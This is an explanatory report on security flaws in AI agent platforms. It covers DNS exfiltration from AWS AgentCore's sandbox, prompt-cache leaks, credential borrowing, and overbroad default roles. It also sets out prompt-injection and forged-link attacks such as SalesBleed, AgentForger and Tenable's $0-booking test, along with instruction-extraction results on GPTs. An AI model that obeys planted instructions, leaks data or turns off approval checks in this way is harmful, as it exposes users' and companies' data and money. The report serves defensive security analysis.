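Customers of AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter choose between three network modes. Public mode has full internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally described the third, Sandbox mode, as completely isolated, but the security company BeyondTrust found that code in this mode could still look up internet domain names (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries*, 2026).

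The Domain Name System (DNS) translates domain names into numerical addresses. When a computer looks up an unfamiliar name, the query passes from server to server until it reaches one run by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can have code in the sandbox add stolen text to the front of the domain name and look up the result. The attacker's server receives the text in the query, and the address it returns can carry instructions. Each lookup holds only a few dozen characters, but the code can make any number of lookups. BeyondTrust used this channel to send commands to the sandbox and copy out files that the interpreter had permission to read. How much an attacker could take therefore depended on the interpreter's permissions, which customers often set too broadly.

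The attacker first has to get code into the interpreter, which may not be hard on an agent platform. In a demonstration, BeyondTrust hid instructions in a spreadsheet, and the model wrote the attacker's code while preparing to analyse the file.

BeyondTrust reported the problem to AWS on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix on November 1 but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead, even though it had rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. AWS then said in a public statement that the service was operating as expected and that the interpreter needed DNS to reach S3, Amazon's file storage. BeyondTrust published its findings, along with that statement, on March 16, 2026, and reports that AWS closed the channel on April 15.

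Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, had found the same channel independently and published its report on April 7. It also found that AgentCore's metadata service returned credentials in response to a plain web request. This mattered most for AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agent's main program. An outsider who tricked that program into fetching an address they chose might have obtained the agent's credentials without running any code. Since February 14, 2026, newly deployed agents have required a session token for such requests, which blocks the simplest form of this attack.

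On April 26, Gebala (2026, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*) ran the same script in all three network modes and found that Sandbox mode no longer resolved external domain names. He believed that AWS had made the change before April 7, but his test can't settle the date. BeyondTrust is probably the better source for the date because it had dealt with AWS directly over the flaw.

The tester was surprised to find that VPC mode, which AWS had recommended to customers who wanted complete isolation, still allowed lookups of outside names. His private network had no route to the internet, but Amazon's default DNS server for private networks forwards lookups from any machine inside. He showed that this path was open but did not send data through it, because he hadn't set up a server to receive stolen data. Lookups of outside names failed once he added Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an Amazon product that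 restricts lookups to an approved list.

The other retest found a second way out of Sandbox mode. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms that the DNS channel is closed but shows that the interpreter can read and write S3 storage belonging to any organisation, including an attacker's. Gebala had suspected something similar but assumed that the interpreter would need permission to use the attacker's storage. Sonrai Security built another two-way control channel without any permissions, by using publicly accessible storage or links that carry their own authorisation.

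| Network mode | Can it look up outside names? | What else can it reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | The whole internet |
| Sandbox | No, since April 2026 | S3 storage, including other organisations' |
| VPC, default DNS | Yes | What the customer's network allows |
| VPC with DNS Firewall | Approved names only | What the customer's network allows |

The S3 access is intentional, and AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having limited external access and names S3 as the service it can use. Sonrai Security accepts that AWS can't know which storage each customer needs, and that a restriction now could break legitimate work. The safest setup for an agent that reads strangers' files is therefore VPC mode with a DNS filter and a rule naming the S3 storage the agent may use, all of which the customer has to configure.

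### Leaks through prompt caches

Even when each customer's code runs on a separate machine, model requests from many customers usually go to the same pool of processors, where providers save work by caching. To read a prompt, a model computes intermediate results for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider can reuse the stored results for that beginning and compute only the rest, so the reply starts sooner. If customers share the cache, someone who guesses the opening of a prompt, sends it, and gets an unusually quick first word learns that another customer recently sent a prompt with that opening.

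In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 providers cached prompts and shared the cache between customers. In tests run in September and October 2024, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times from such pairs with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tries. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers. One of the seven was OpenAI, which did so for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared a cache only within one customer organisation. At least five providers changed their practice or documentation after Gu and colleagues told them about the findings.

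The fixes seem to have worked for customers who deal with a provider directly. In November and December 2025, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) found no cache sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks. Sharing reappeared when requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards its customers' prompts to many providers under its own accounts. For Groq, every prompt that one OpenRouter user had sent produced a cache hit for another user, while for OpenAI 4.8% did. These providers isolate organisations from each other, but treat all of OpenRouter's customers as one organisation. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys.

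Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the same problem more widely, using a test that doesn't measure response times. Many providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, because they charge less for them. In the test, Alice sends a long random prompt, Bob sends the same prompt, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something unrelated. Cached-token counts of (0, *h*, *h*, 0), where *h* is positive, mean that Bob's request used Alice's cache, and (0, 0, *h*, 0) means that it did not. All five open-source gateways they ran leaked between customers who shared one provider account, and none gave customers separate accounts by default. On OpenRouter, 12 of the 28 model listings they tested leaked, and those 12 carried about a third of the eligible traffic.

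A cache hit usually confirms only text that the attacker already has. For example, it might reveal that someone behind the gateway is using a particular confidential template, but not who. Recovering unknown text means guessing it piece by piece, and many gateways are too erratic for that. On one live route, Sun and colleagues recovered a planted 16-bit secret, about the size of two typed characters. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three earlier attacks that rebuilt victims' prompts with complete success, but at least two of them ran in controlled settings, and a live service is much noisier.

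Agents are still convenient targets. Providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens, which would make short private messages hard to probe. But an agent's prompt begins with long instructions and tool descriptions, which are sometimes public. Sun and colleagues checked 17 such openings from three coding agents, and all exceeded 1,024 tokens. An attacker can copy a public opening and then guess the private text that follows. An agent platform that sends every tenant's prompts to an outside model provider under one account is in the same position as a gateway, although none of these tests covered such a platform.

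A large gateway can't solve the problem by giving each customer a separate provider account. OpenAI isolates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers simply buy more organisations. Anthropic's own service isolates them by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more than 100 customers must make some of them share a workspace.

*Governing the KV Cache* traces the attacks to cache entries that depend only on the text of a prompt, and proposes adding a secret value for each authenticated customer so that identical prompts from two customers no longer match. With complete separation, each customer's first request must be processed in full, including instructions that everyone uses. Sun and colleagues instead put the secret value after the shared instructions at the start of the prompt, so that those instructions stay in a common cache and only the private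 remainder is separated. They estimated that this would raise costs by a modest 1.7% to 2.5%.

Separate caches do not close every timing channel. *Mirage* (2026) lists two others that researchers have exploited. One uses the lengths of the pieces in which an encrypted reply arrives. The other uses timing changes from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words ahead and the main model checks them.

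## Whose access rights an agent uses

An agent's access inside the company that owns it depends mostly on the account it uses to sign in to the mailbox, the order database or the accounting system. Keeping customers apart does not determine this access. The account can belong to the person who runs the agent, the agent's author, or the agent itself.

### Invoker, author or agent

| The agent acts as | Actor in the connected service's log | What goes wrong |
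|---|---|---|
| Its invoker | The invoker, in some services with the agent alongside | Planted text or a malicious author can use everything the invoker can open. Unattended runs fail because nobody is there to sign in |
| Its author | The author, whoever started the run | Every invoker borrows the author's rights |
| Itself | The agent | Every invoker borrows the agent's rights, which are often too broad. The entry may not show who asked |

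A shared agent is usually safest when it acts as the person invoking it, because colleagues can't use it to get anything they couldn't open themselves. Microsoft does this with a token that names the user as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". A service that stores both can distinguish a file the user opened by hand from one the agent opened for them. If it stores only the subject, the agent's mistakes will look like the user's.

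The invoker's rights can still be far wider than the task requires. When the finance director asks the invoice agent about a supplier, instructions hidden in that supplier's email can make the agent use the director's access, which covers much more than invoices.

### Reaching payments through the clerk's account

The clerk's invoice agent uses the clerk's own accounts. Suppose the clerk shares it with the whole office. A warehouse colleague with no login for the accounting system mentions the agent in Slack and asks it to draft a £600 payment to a haulage firm.

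The platform checks that the colleague may run the agent. The instructions tell the agent to draft a payment only if an invoice matches an order, but the model may accept the colleague's claim that it does. The accounting connector then attaches the clerk's token. The accounting system confirms that the clerk may create drafts, and nothing in the request refers to the warehouse.

The accounting log now shows that the clerk created a draft for £600. The platform's trace may contain the Slack message, but an auditor would first have to suspect that the draft came from an agent, then find the run and match the times. The clerk still has to release the money, but might do so without checking the draft because the agent's other drafts all came from matched invoices. Reading data is even easier, because a lookup changes nothing and the approval setting wouldn't apply if the colleague asked for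 a supplier's bank details.

Microsoft (2026) lists author authentication among ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio and warns that every user "inherits the maker's permissions". It is less clear how often authors choose this setting and how often they accept it as the default. Microsoft states that tools use the end user's credentials by default and that authors get a warning if they change this. But the same post describes author authentication as the default for "certain tools", and BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* reports that the platform often preselects it. The default probably varies by tool, so an author can't assume it is safe.

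Some authors want this effect. In January 2026, Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft help forum how to let an agent's users get answers from ServiceNow, a system for IT support requests, through Duffy's own read-only access. A co-worker eventually pointed out the option for maker-provided credentials, which worked. This may be reasonable for support tickets, but it lets the agent's author decide who can read ServiceNow, when whoever runs ServiceNow would normally decide that.

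Administrators can now forbid the practice with a control that blocks maker credentials. Its general release date is August 25, 2026, according to a Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio, and it is off by default. Once an administrator enables it, every tool in the affected agents needs a live sign-in from the user. Microsoft cautions that scheduled and background agents then fail. The control therefore suits agents that people chat with, but it would stop the clerk's morning run. An unattended agent needs some stored authority, and if that shouldn't be the clerk's, the agent needs its own account.

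### Double Agents: default rights on Vertex AI

On hosting platforms, default permissions often determine what an agent's own account can open. Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine ran agents under a "service agent", an account that Google creates and manages for each product in a customer's project. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes what that account's default permissions allowed.

The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested the account's credentials from the metadata service. They could use these to list and read everything in every Cloud Storage bucket in the customer's project. They had written the agent themselves, so the test shows what a malicious author could do. Someone who shares a ready-made agent with such a tool hidden in it could do the same. At the wholesaler, an employee with permission to deploy agents but not to open the payroll files could have read them this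 way.

Unit 42 also used the credentials to download private container images that an ordinary customer account couldn't open. These images contain the software Google uses to run the service. Unit 42 could also list other restricted images it hadn't known about. In the Google-managed project that hosted the agent, it found deployment files naming another internal bucket, but it didn't have permission to open that bucket. Unit 42 doesn't report reaching another customer's data.

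Another weakness was that the token's scopes, which set the kinds of service it could be used for, included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers couldn't narrow them. Google's separate access rules did not give the agent access to those services by default, so the token alone couldn't be used to open anyone's mail.

Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also told Unit 42 that controls prevent the service agent from altering the production images, which rules out the worst case, where an attacker plants code in software that other customers run. Google has since changed the deployment process, and the demonstration code may no longer work.

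Its main advice to customers was to use their own service account, limited to the permissions the job needs. This is a sound remedy for the storage problem because, although code inside the agent may still be able to fetch the token, the token would give access to much less. The remedy depends on customers knowing that the default permissions are too broad, which few would learn from deploying an agent that works.

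### Agent God Mode: default roles on AgentCore

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore had a similar problem between agents. This command-line program sets up everything an agent needs, including a role, which is AWS's term for an identity with a set of permissions. Unit 42 found a flaw it named Agent God Mode, in which the automatically created role's permissions covered resources throughout the customer's AWS account instead of only the agent's own.

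The role let any agent read or change any other agent's memory if it knew the memory's identifier. That identifier was hard to guess, but the same role let the agent download every container image in the account. Unit 42 downloaded a second agent's image and found the identifier in a configuration file. An attacker who controlled one agent could therefore copy another's conversation history or plant false notes to steer its later runs.

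The role also allowed an agent to start any other agent and use any Code Interpreter in the account. Each interpreter has its own role, so an attacker could look for one with more rights than the hijacked agent. Like Rogue Agent on Dialogflow, the attack stayed within one customer's boundary, but it needed no sandbox flaw because the permissions allowed every step.

Unit 42 reported this in November 2025 and received AWS's clarifications on January 28, 2026. AWS said the generated roles have a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a documentation warning that the roles are for development and testing, and advised customers to write a narrower role for each production agent.

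That is a fair description of the tool's purpose but a weak safeguard, because a team that has deployed a working agent with one command has little reason to go back and replace its role. In June 2026, Torkura repeated the attack with two test agents (*AgentCore or AgentSore*, 2026). The attack itself took less than a minute, and one request returned the victim agent's conversation history, including the test's API credentials and revenue figures. AWS's audit log didn't record the memory reads and writes until the customer turned on logging for an extra category of events, and even then it hid the text the attacker had planted.

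Torkura, whose company sells attack simulations, adds that AWS now directs users to a newer command-line tool. Switching to it doesn't by itself narrow the roles that the old tool created, so existing agents still need a review.

### Agents that call other agents

Access rights are harder to follow when one agent can call another. Microsoft introduced Connected Agents for Copilot Studio in 2025 so that makers could reuse each other's work. A maker who builds an email-sending agent, for example, can let other agents call it. Zenity Labs' *Connected Agents* found that new agents had this setting on by default, which opened their tools and knowledge to other agents in the same environment (a workspace with its own data and policies).

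Zenity Labs, the research arm of an agent security vendor, tested this on a customer support agent that sent email from a company's support address. The email tool used the agent owner's credentials because replies had to come from that mailbox. The researchers connected a malicious agent to the support agent and used it to send messages that appeared to come from the company. The malicious agent's activity tab recorded the call, but the support agent's tab showed nothing. The support agent's owner also couldn't see in Copilot Studio which agents had connected to it.

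The wholesaler could end up in the same position without an attacker. If someone connects the stock-control agent to the invoice agent to help the stock-control agent answer questions about deliveries, everyone who uses it may be able to reach the accounting system through the clerk's login. The accounting system would still record only the clerk as the user.

Underhill (2025) reported the finding in the trade press on December 30, 2025, in *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors*. Microsoft is not known to have replied publicly to Zenity Labs, but according to its documentation page *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, connections within an environment are open by default, and an agent's owner can turn them off. The maker who adds the connection must own the other agent or have it shared with them.

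This condition makes the exposure narrower than Zenity Labs' statement that "ALL other agents" in the environment can call an agent. Zenity Labs describes a maker with "Editor" permission on the target. Its advice to treat every connectable agent as open to anonymous internet users overstates the exposure unless a colleague with the required sharing permission connects the agent to a public chatbot. The missing record in the called agent's activity tab is the more serious problem, and Microsoft's condition doesn't address it.

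Information can also leak from the calling agent to the agent it calls. By default, Microsoft passes the conversation history along with the task, though the maker can clear a box to prevent this. Anything a user has told the stock-control agent may therefore reach an agent the user has never heard of.

Running tools with the end user's credentials prevents most of this borrowing, because the called agent can then do only what that user can. It doesn't suit the support mailbox, where every reply has to come from one address. The owner of an agent like that should turn connections off.

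### Document search and shared memory

An agent can also reveal a document without misusing anyone's login. To answer questions from a large collection, a platform typically copies the documents into a search index, finds the passages closest in meaning or wording to the question, and adds them to the model's prompt. The original folder's permissions don't automatically carry over to the index. If the clerk adds a folder of supplier contracts to the agent's knowledge, a question about delivery terms may bring up a passage containing a confidential discount because it is the closest match.

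Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap: search returns what is relevant, whether or not the user is permitted to see it. They define secure search for a user *u* who enters a query *q* over a collection *D* as returning only this set:

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

Here θ is the lowest relevance score that counts as a match, and *P* is the policy that determines which documents each user may see. Ordinary search checks only relevance, so it can return forbidden documents. Better ranking doesn't prevent this, because a forbidden document may be the best answer.

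The proposed remedy is to check access on the server. The system labels each document with its owner when it enters the index, and every passage inherits the label. When a query arrives, the server checks whether the user may search the collection, then removes any passage the user may not see. Only the remaining passages go into the prompt, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal the removed ones.

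Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat tested this in OGX, an open-source framework. They created three artificial tenants, for finance, engineering and legal, with 100 documents each and some overlap in topics. They compared four set-ups, with the check on or off and the agent's loop running on the user's side or on the server. Each set-up received 300 permitted queries, 300 attempts to find another tenant's documents, and 90 prompt injections.

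Without the check, 98–100% of the cross-tenant attempts returned at least one forbidden passage, and the injections retrieved another tenant's data in 80% of cases when the loop ran on the user's side and 62% when it ran on the server. With the check, all these rates fell to zero. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the model took several seconds to answer.

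The testers requested documents they knew were in the shared index, so the high leakage rates are not surprising and don't measure how often ordinary questions cause leaks. The design nearly guarantees the zeros if the labels and the user's identity are correct, which Arceo and Narsing assume. The test therefore shows that the check takes little time and works when its information is accurate. It doesn't test whether a company can keep labels accurate as people change jobs and files change owners, which is harder.

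When the database can't filter during the search, the system has to discard forbidden passages afterwards, which can leave almost none. In a test that fetched five times as many passages as needed before filtering, the share of relevant passages among the top five results fell from 100% in an index of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000, because other tenants' passages had filled the list. Nothing leaked, but the agent would have been useless, and its owner would be tempted to switch the check off. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search.

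In these tests, the check stopped every leak whether the loop ran on the server or on the user's side. But a program on the user's side can skip the check by calling an unprotected search instead. Running the loop on the server prevents this, though it added about three seconds per answer in the tests. Workspace builders and low-code platforms already run the loop themselves. On code-hosting platforms, the customer's programmers have to build the check into their own service.

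The access check must also use the identity of the person who will receive the results. If a warehouse colleague uses a clerk's agent, and the agent searches the contracts with the clerk's credentials, the server checks the clerk's access rights instead of the colleague's. The colleague can then see contracts they may not be allowed to read, even if the filter works correctly.

Memory needs the same access controls as documents. Suppose the director asks the invoice agent about a supplier the company plans to drop, and the agent saves a note. If all invokers share one memory, the next person to ask about that supplier may learn of the plan. Longer conversations carry a similar risk because a document's text stays in the conversation after its reader loses permission to open it. Arceo and Narsing recommend storing conversations separately for each tenant and checking permissions again at every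 turn. If several colleagues share an agent, their conversations would also have to be stored separately for each person.

### Separate agent identities

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives each agent its own identity in the directory where a company manages its staff accounts. Microsoft creates the identity from a "blueprint", a template for one kind of agent. The agent has no password or key, and the blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for it when needed. These tokens work only in the tenant where the identity exists. An identity can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent.

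Some agents need a mailbox or calendar, which requires a user account. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced agent accounts in Copilot Studio in October 2026. They are for agents that belong to the organisation and outlast any one employee's job. Microsoft pairs each account with an agent identity. It advises against giving an agent an ordinary staff account, partly because its sign-in policies for people don't apply correctly to agents and routine clean-ups may remove the agent's access.

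With a separate identity, the clerk's agent no longer depends on the clerk's login, and its actions no longer appear under the clerk's name. An administrator can disable one agent, every agent of one kind or all agents in the company, and can have an agent's access blocked when its risk level rises. If a sponsor leaves, Microsoft transfers the role to the sponsor's manager. That should reduce the number of agents with no accountable owner, another of the ten misconfigurations on Microsoft's list.

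Not all Copilot Studio agents have Entra identities yet. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* reported in July 2026 that new agents get one automatically, though Microsoft makes this depend on a setting for each environment. Existing agents keep their older registrations, and Microsoft tells customers who want to move one to create a new agent and configure it again by hand. The longest-running agents, which may also be the least well understood, are therefore the most work to move.

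Administrators can see which connectors an agent's identity covers, but the platform enforces those limits at run time only when the agent runs in Teams, according to Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio*. In other channels, connectors still use the older sign-in method. Blocking an agent's identity by policy may therefore stop the agent in Teams while its connectors continue to work on a website.

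Microsoft's audit logs are also easy to misread because they don't separate agents from other identities by default, although sign-in logs have a filter for agents. The audit logs list an agent identity's actions under "service principals", the category for ordinary applications, and actions by an agent's user account under users. An investigator can look up the identifier to check whether the actor was an agent, and Microsoft has added log fields for the actor's agent type and blueprint.

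Giving an agent its own identity also doesn't limit its rights or verify who is asking it to act. AgentCore's agents had their own roles, and Agent God Mode was possible because those roles were too broad. If the wholesaler gives the invoice agent its own account with permission to draft payments, the warehouse colleague can still ask it in Slack to draft one. The accounting log would correctly show the agent as the actor but might not show the colleague. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* tells administrators to distinguish between an agent identity, an agent acting for a user and an agent's user account, because access works differently for each.

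The clerk's agent does two jobs that need different rights. The morning run could use an agent identity that reads a dedicated invoice mailbox and creates drafts, and only the scheduler could start it. Questions from Slack could go to a second agent that signs in as the person asking and has no payment tool. This would be more work for the clerk than sharing one agent with the office, and some colleagues would get fewer answers.

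## Attacks on agents built by honest authors

Splitting the clerk's invoice agent in two reduces what an attacker can gain from either half, but each half can still be attacked. While an honest author is building an agent, an attacker may be able to insert text into its definition. Once the agent is running, an attacker can send it text that the author never sees.

### AgentForger: an agent built by a link

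An author normally reviews a ChatGPT agent's tools and approval settings and tests it in a preview before publishing it. Zenity Labs found an attack, which it named AgentForger, that does all this in someone else's name with one link.

The builder's web page accepted two settings in its URL, one to select a template and one containing a first instruction for the builder. Pre-filled links are a common convenience, but this page submitted the instruction as soon as it loaded, without waiting for the user to read it and press send.

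1. The attacker emails the victim a link. It leads to the real ChatGPT site, so checking the domain doesn't give it away. In the example that The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reproduces, the email offers a time-saving agent template.
2. The victim clicks, and the builder opens in the victim's logged-in session and starts on the attacker's instruction.
3. The builder creates an agent and attaches connectors that the victim had authorised earlier, such as Outlook and Slack. No consent screen appears, because the victim has already consented.
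4. The builder changes Outlook's approval setting from "Always ask" to "Never ask".
5. It publishes the agent with several hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent runs every five minutes.
6. It starts the preview. This is a real run on the victim's accounts, with the new approval settings.

From then on the attacker controlled the agent by email. On every run it searched the victim's mailbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the instructions in them and emailed back the results. This continued even if the victim closed the browser and never opened ChatGPT again.

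In a demonstration, Zenity Labs also used such an agent to map the organisation's staff and projects, find a board presentation about planned job cuts and a file of employees' pay, and send colleagues a Teams message with a link to a fake login page. The agent also found a password in Slack. For that search, the researchers told it the task was a data-protection exercise, which suggests they expected the model to refuse a plain request.

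AgentForger is a form of cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an old attack on websites. When someone logs in to a site, the browser typically stores a token and attaches it to later requests to that site, even if the request starts from a link in an email. A forged link can therefore make a logged-in customer's browser order a bank transfer with valid credentials. The browser is a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. Websites usually defend against CSRF by requiring more than a page load before they change anything, and by adding to their own forms a value that outsiders can't guess and so can't put in a link.

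A single forged request to an agent builder can start a long series of changes. Zenity Labs traces the damage to two causes: the builder acted on text from a link without asking the user to confirm it, and the same text could change security settings, including approvals and schedules. The second cause probably did more harm. If the builder hadn't been able to change the approval setting, the forged agent should have stopped at its first outgoing email and waited for the victim's consent.

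Zenity Labs reported the flaw on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8. According to The Decoder, OpenAI removed the affected setting from the link, which deals with the first cause. Neither account mentions a change to the second cause. If the builder can still turn off approvals in response to a sentence, an attacker might supply that sentence another way, such as in a document that an author asks the builder to work from.

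The attack needed a victim who was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already authorised at least one connector. Many employees at a company that uses the product would qualify. An attentive victim could have noticed the agent, because the builder worked on a page the victim had just opened and the instructions that Zenity Labs published contain nothing to hide the finished agent. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* therefore exaggerates a little in calling the agent invisible. A victim who didn't notice the agent being built would have had few further chances, because it no longer asked for approval.

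Comparing the agent's behaviour with its instructions wouldn't expose this kind of hijacking, because the attacker wrote the instructions and the agent followed them. The platform, however, treated the victim as the author. An investigator would have to look at how the agent was created and ask why an employee had published an agent that ran every five minutes with approvals turned off.

The Playbook-import flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX, CVE-2026-4764, affects the same stage of an agent's life. The import function lacked an authorisation check, and INCIBE rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10. The attacker had to be logged in with certain roles, so an outsider with a link could not have exploited it.

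### Why a written rule is not an access control

Suppose a travel company's agent has the instruction "show customers only their own bookings". The author may think this is enough to keep bookings private, and it will usually seem to be, because most customers ask only about their own trips.

An access control in the booking system identifies the customer from a login and returns a record only if that customer owns it, however the request is worded. But the model processes a written rule along with everything else in the prompt, including the customer's message, and a clever message may override the rule. The model may also lack the information it needs to follow the rule. Unless the surrounding software provides the customer's identity, the model has to rely on the customer's claim about which bookings are theirs.

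In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the security company Tenable describes testing such an agent. Tenable built a travel-booking agent on Copilot Studio that could create, read and update bookings in a SharePoint list of invented customers and card numbers. The agent had restrictive instructions and at first refused to list its tools. The testers then worded the request as if it were part of the agent's own instructions, and the agent described every action it could take.

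The testers got other people's bookings even more easily. They asked for three bookings by number and received all three, with card details. When they set up the agent, they had tried to prevent this by giving it the tool that fetches one item instead of the tool that fetches several, but the model called the single-item tool three times.

The testers also got a free trip by using a short prompt injection to make the agent change the price from $1,000 to $0. The agent had an update tool so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests, but the tool could also write to the price field.

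This evidence comes from one agent built by Tenable, which sells protection for such agents and doesn't report how many attempts failed. A better model might well have refused to change the price. It is harder to see how it could have refused the request for the bookings, since an honest customer with three trips might ask for them in the same words.

To turn the rule into an access control, the author would need a narrower tool. For instance, a "show my bookings" tool would take no booking number from the model. The software would fill in the customer's identity from the login, and the booking system would return only that customer's records. Tenable's advice covers part of this by recommending limiting updates to particular fields and splitting up data stores where necessary, so that an agent that changes travel dates has no access to prices or card numbers.

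### SalesBleed: instructions in a web form

In Tenable's test, the attacker talked to the agent. An attacker can also leave text where the agent will find it later, as Zenity Labs did in SalesBleed, its attack on Salesforce's Agentforce.

Companies that use Salesforce can put a form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites. Whatever a visitor types into it is saved in the company's sales database as a lead, the record of a possible customer. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack through this form. The attacker typed in instructions, which had no effect until an Agentforce agent processed the lead during normal business. The agent treated the text as instructions and used its record-search tool to look up the names of the company's other customers and the sizes of their deals. It then sent this information to the attacker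 through DNS lookups, which BeyondTrust had also used to get data out of AgentCore's sandbox. Nobody at the company had to click anything, and the attacker never logged in to Salesforce.

Salesforce already had a control against leaks of this kind. When Agentforce displays an agent's reply in the Salesforce web app, it removes any web address that isn't on a list of trusted ones, as the security vendor PromptArmor explains. The tenant administrator maintains the list, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. SalesBleed bypassed this control. Zenity Labs reported it in June 2026, and Salesforce completed its fix on August 18.

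The trusted list was a response to ForcedLeak, an attack through the same kind of form, which The Hacker News (2025) covered a year earlier. In between, Capsule Security found that attackers could extract company data through public forms on both Agentforce and Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that both vendors issued patches.

Salesforce's fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed blocked a route for sending data out, but the agents still read text from strangers and have access to customer records. This is understandable, since a sales agent that can't read leads is of little use, but the next researcher only has to find another route. An attacker may also be able to do harm without extracting data. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that the SalesBleed attack could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in a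 company's Slack. Zenity Labs warns that any agent that combines text from strangers, access to private data and a way to send data out has the same weakness. This combination is essentially Willison's lethal trifecta.

Attackers have started planting such text outside researchers' tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden instructions meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments.

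### Tests on popular GPTs

Single demonstrations show little about how common these weaknesses are. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) attacked about 96 GPTs, the top-ranked ones in each category of OpenAI's store. The GPTs ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5. OpenAI's newer agents combine much the same parts.

Wu and colleagues first tried to extract information that authors might want to keep private. A plain request to repeat the instructions worked on 80.2% of the GPTs. Some well-known tricks, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules, failed on all of the 19 or so that resisted. A newer method, which puts many examples of compliance before the request, worked on 84.2% of those. The GPTs also gave details of their custom tools and knowledge files in every test, which covered 40 tools and 24 files. An author should therefore assume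 that users can read an agent's instructions and files, and keep passwords and confidential prices out of both.

In the second set of tests, Wu and colleagues tried to make GPTs misuse their built-in tools, for example by generating a violent image or listing the system files of the machine that runs their code. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Where the testers put the request | GPTs included | Success rate |
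|---|---|---|
| In the chat, worded plainly | All with the tool | 40.5% |
| In the chat, with the most effective disguise | Only those that resisted the plain request | 75.8% |
| In another program that the GPT could read | All with the tool | 92.2% |
| In an uploaded file | All with the tool | 95.4% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that GPTs are less well defended against instructions in files and other programs than against instructions in the chat, but their figures support a weaker claim. They tried disguised requests only on GPTs that had already resisted a plain one. Across both stages, requests in the chat succeeded about 86% of the time, not far below the rates for the other two routes.

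The bigger problem with the last two rows is that the user told the GPT to follow the instructions in the program or file. An honest user whose agent happens to open a poisoned document hasn't done that. The tests therefore measure how easily a user can get a forbidden request past the safeguards by moving it out of the chat. They are weak evidence of how often a stranger's document would take over someone else's agent.

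### Direct and indirect attacks compared

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, come closer to answering that question. They built working imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and gave agents realistic jobs in them. In an indirect attack, an honest user sets an ordinary task, but a third party has planted instructions in the data, a tool's description or a skill. In a direct attack, the user is the attacker. The benchmark has nearly 2,000 tasks of each kind. An attack counts as successful only if the harm happens in the simulated service, for instance if money leaves an account.

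They tested eight combinations of a model and a framework, which is the ready-made software that runs the agent's loop. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and ADK is Google's kit for building agents.

| Framework and model | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Direct attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
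| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini-3-Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Seven of the eight were more vulnerable to direct attacks. Chen and colleagues put the gap at over 20%, but in the overall figures it ranges from about 2 to 18 percentage points. The two sets of tasks also had different harmful goals, so the smaller gaps may not reflect a real difference in vulnerability. Still, the results don't support the idea that agents generally resist attacks from their own users better than attacks in text written by strangers.

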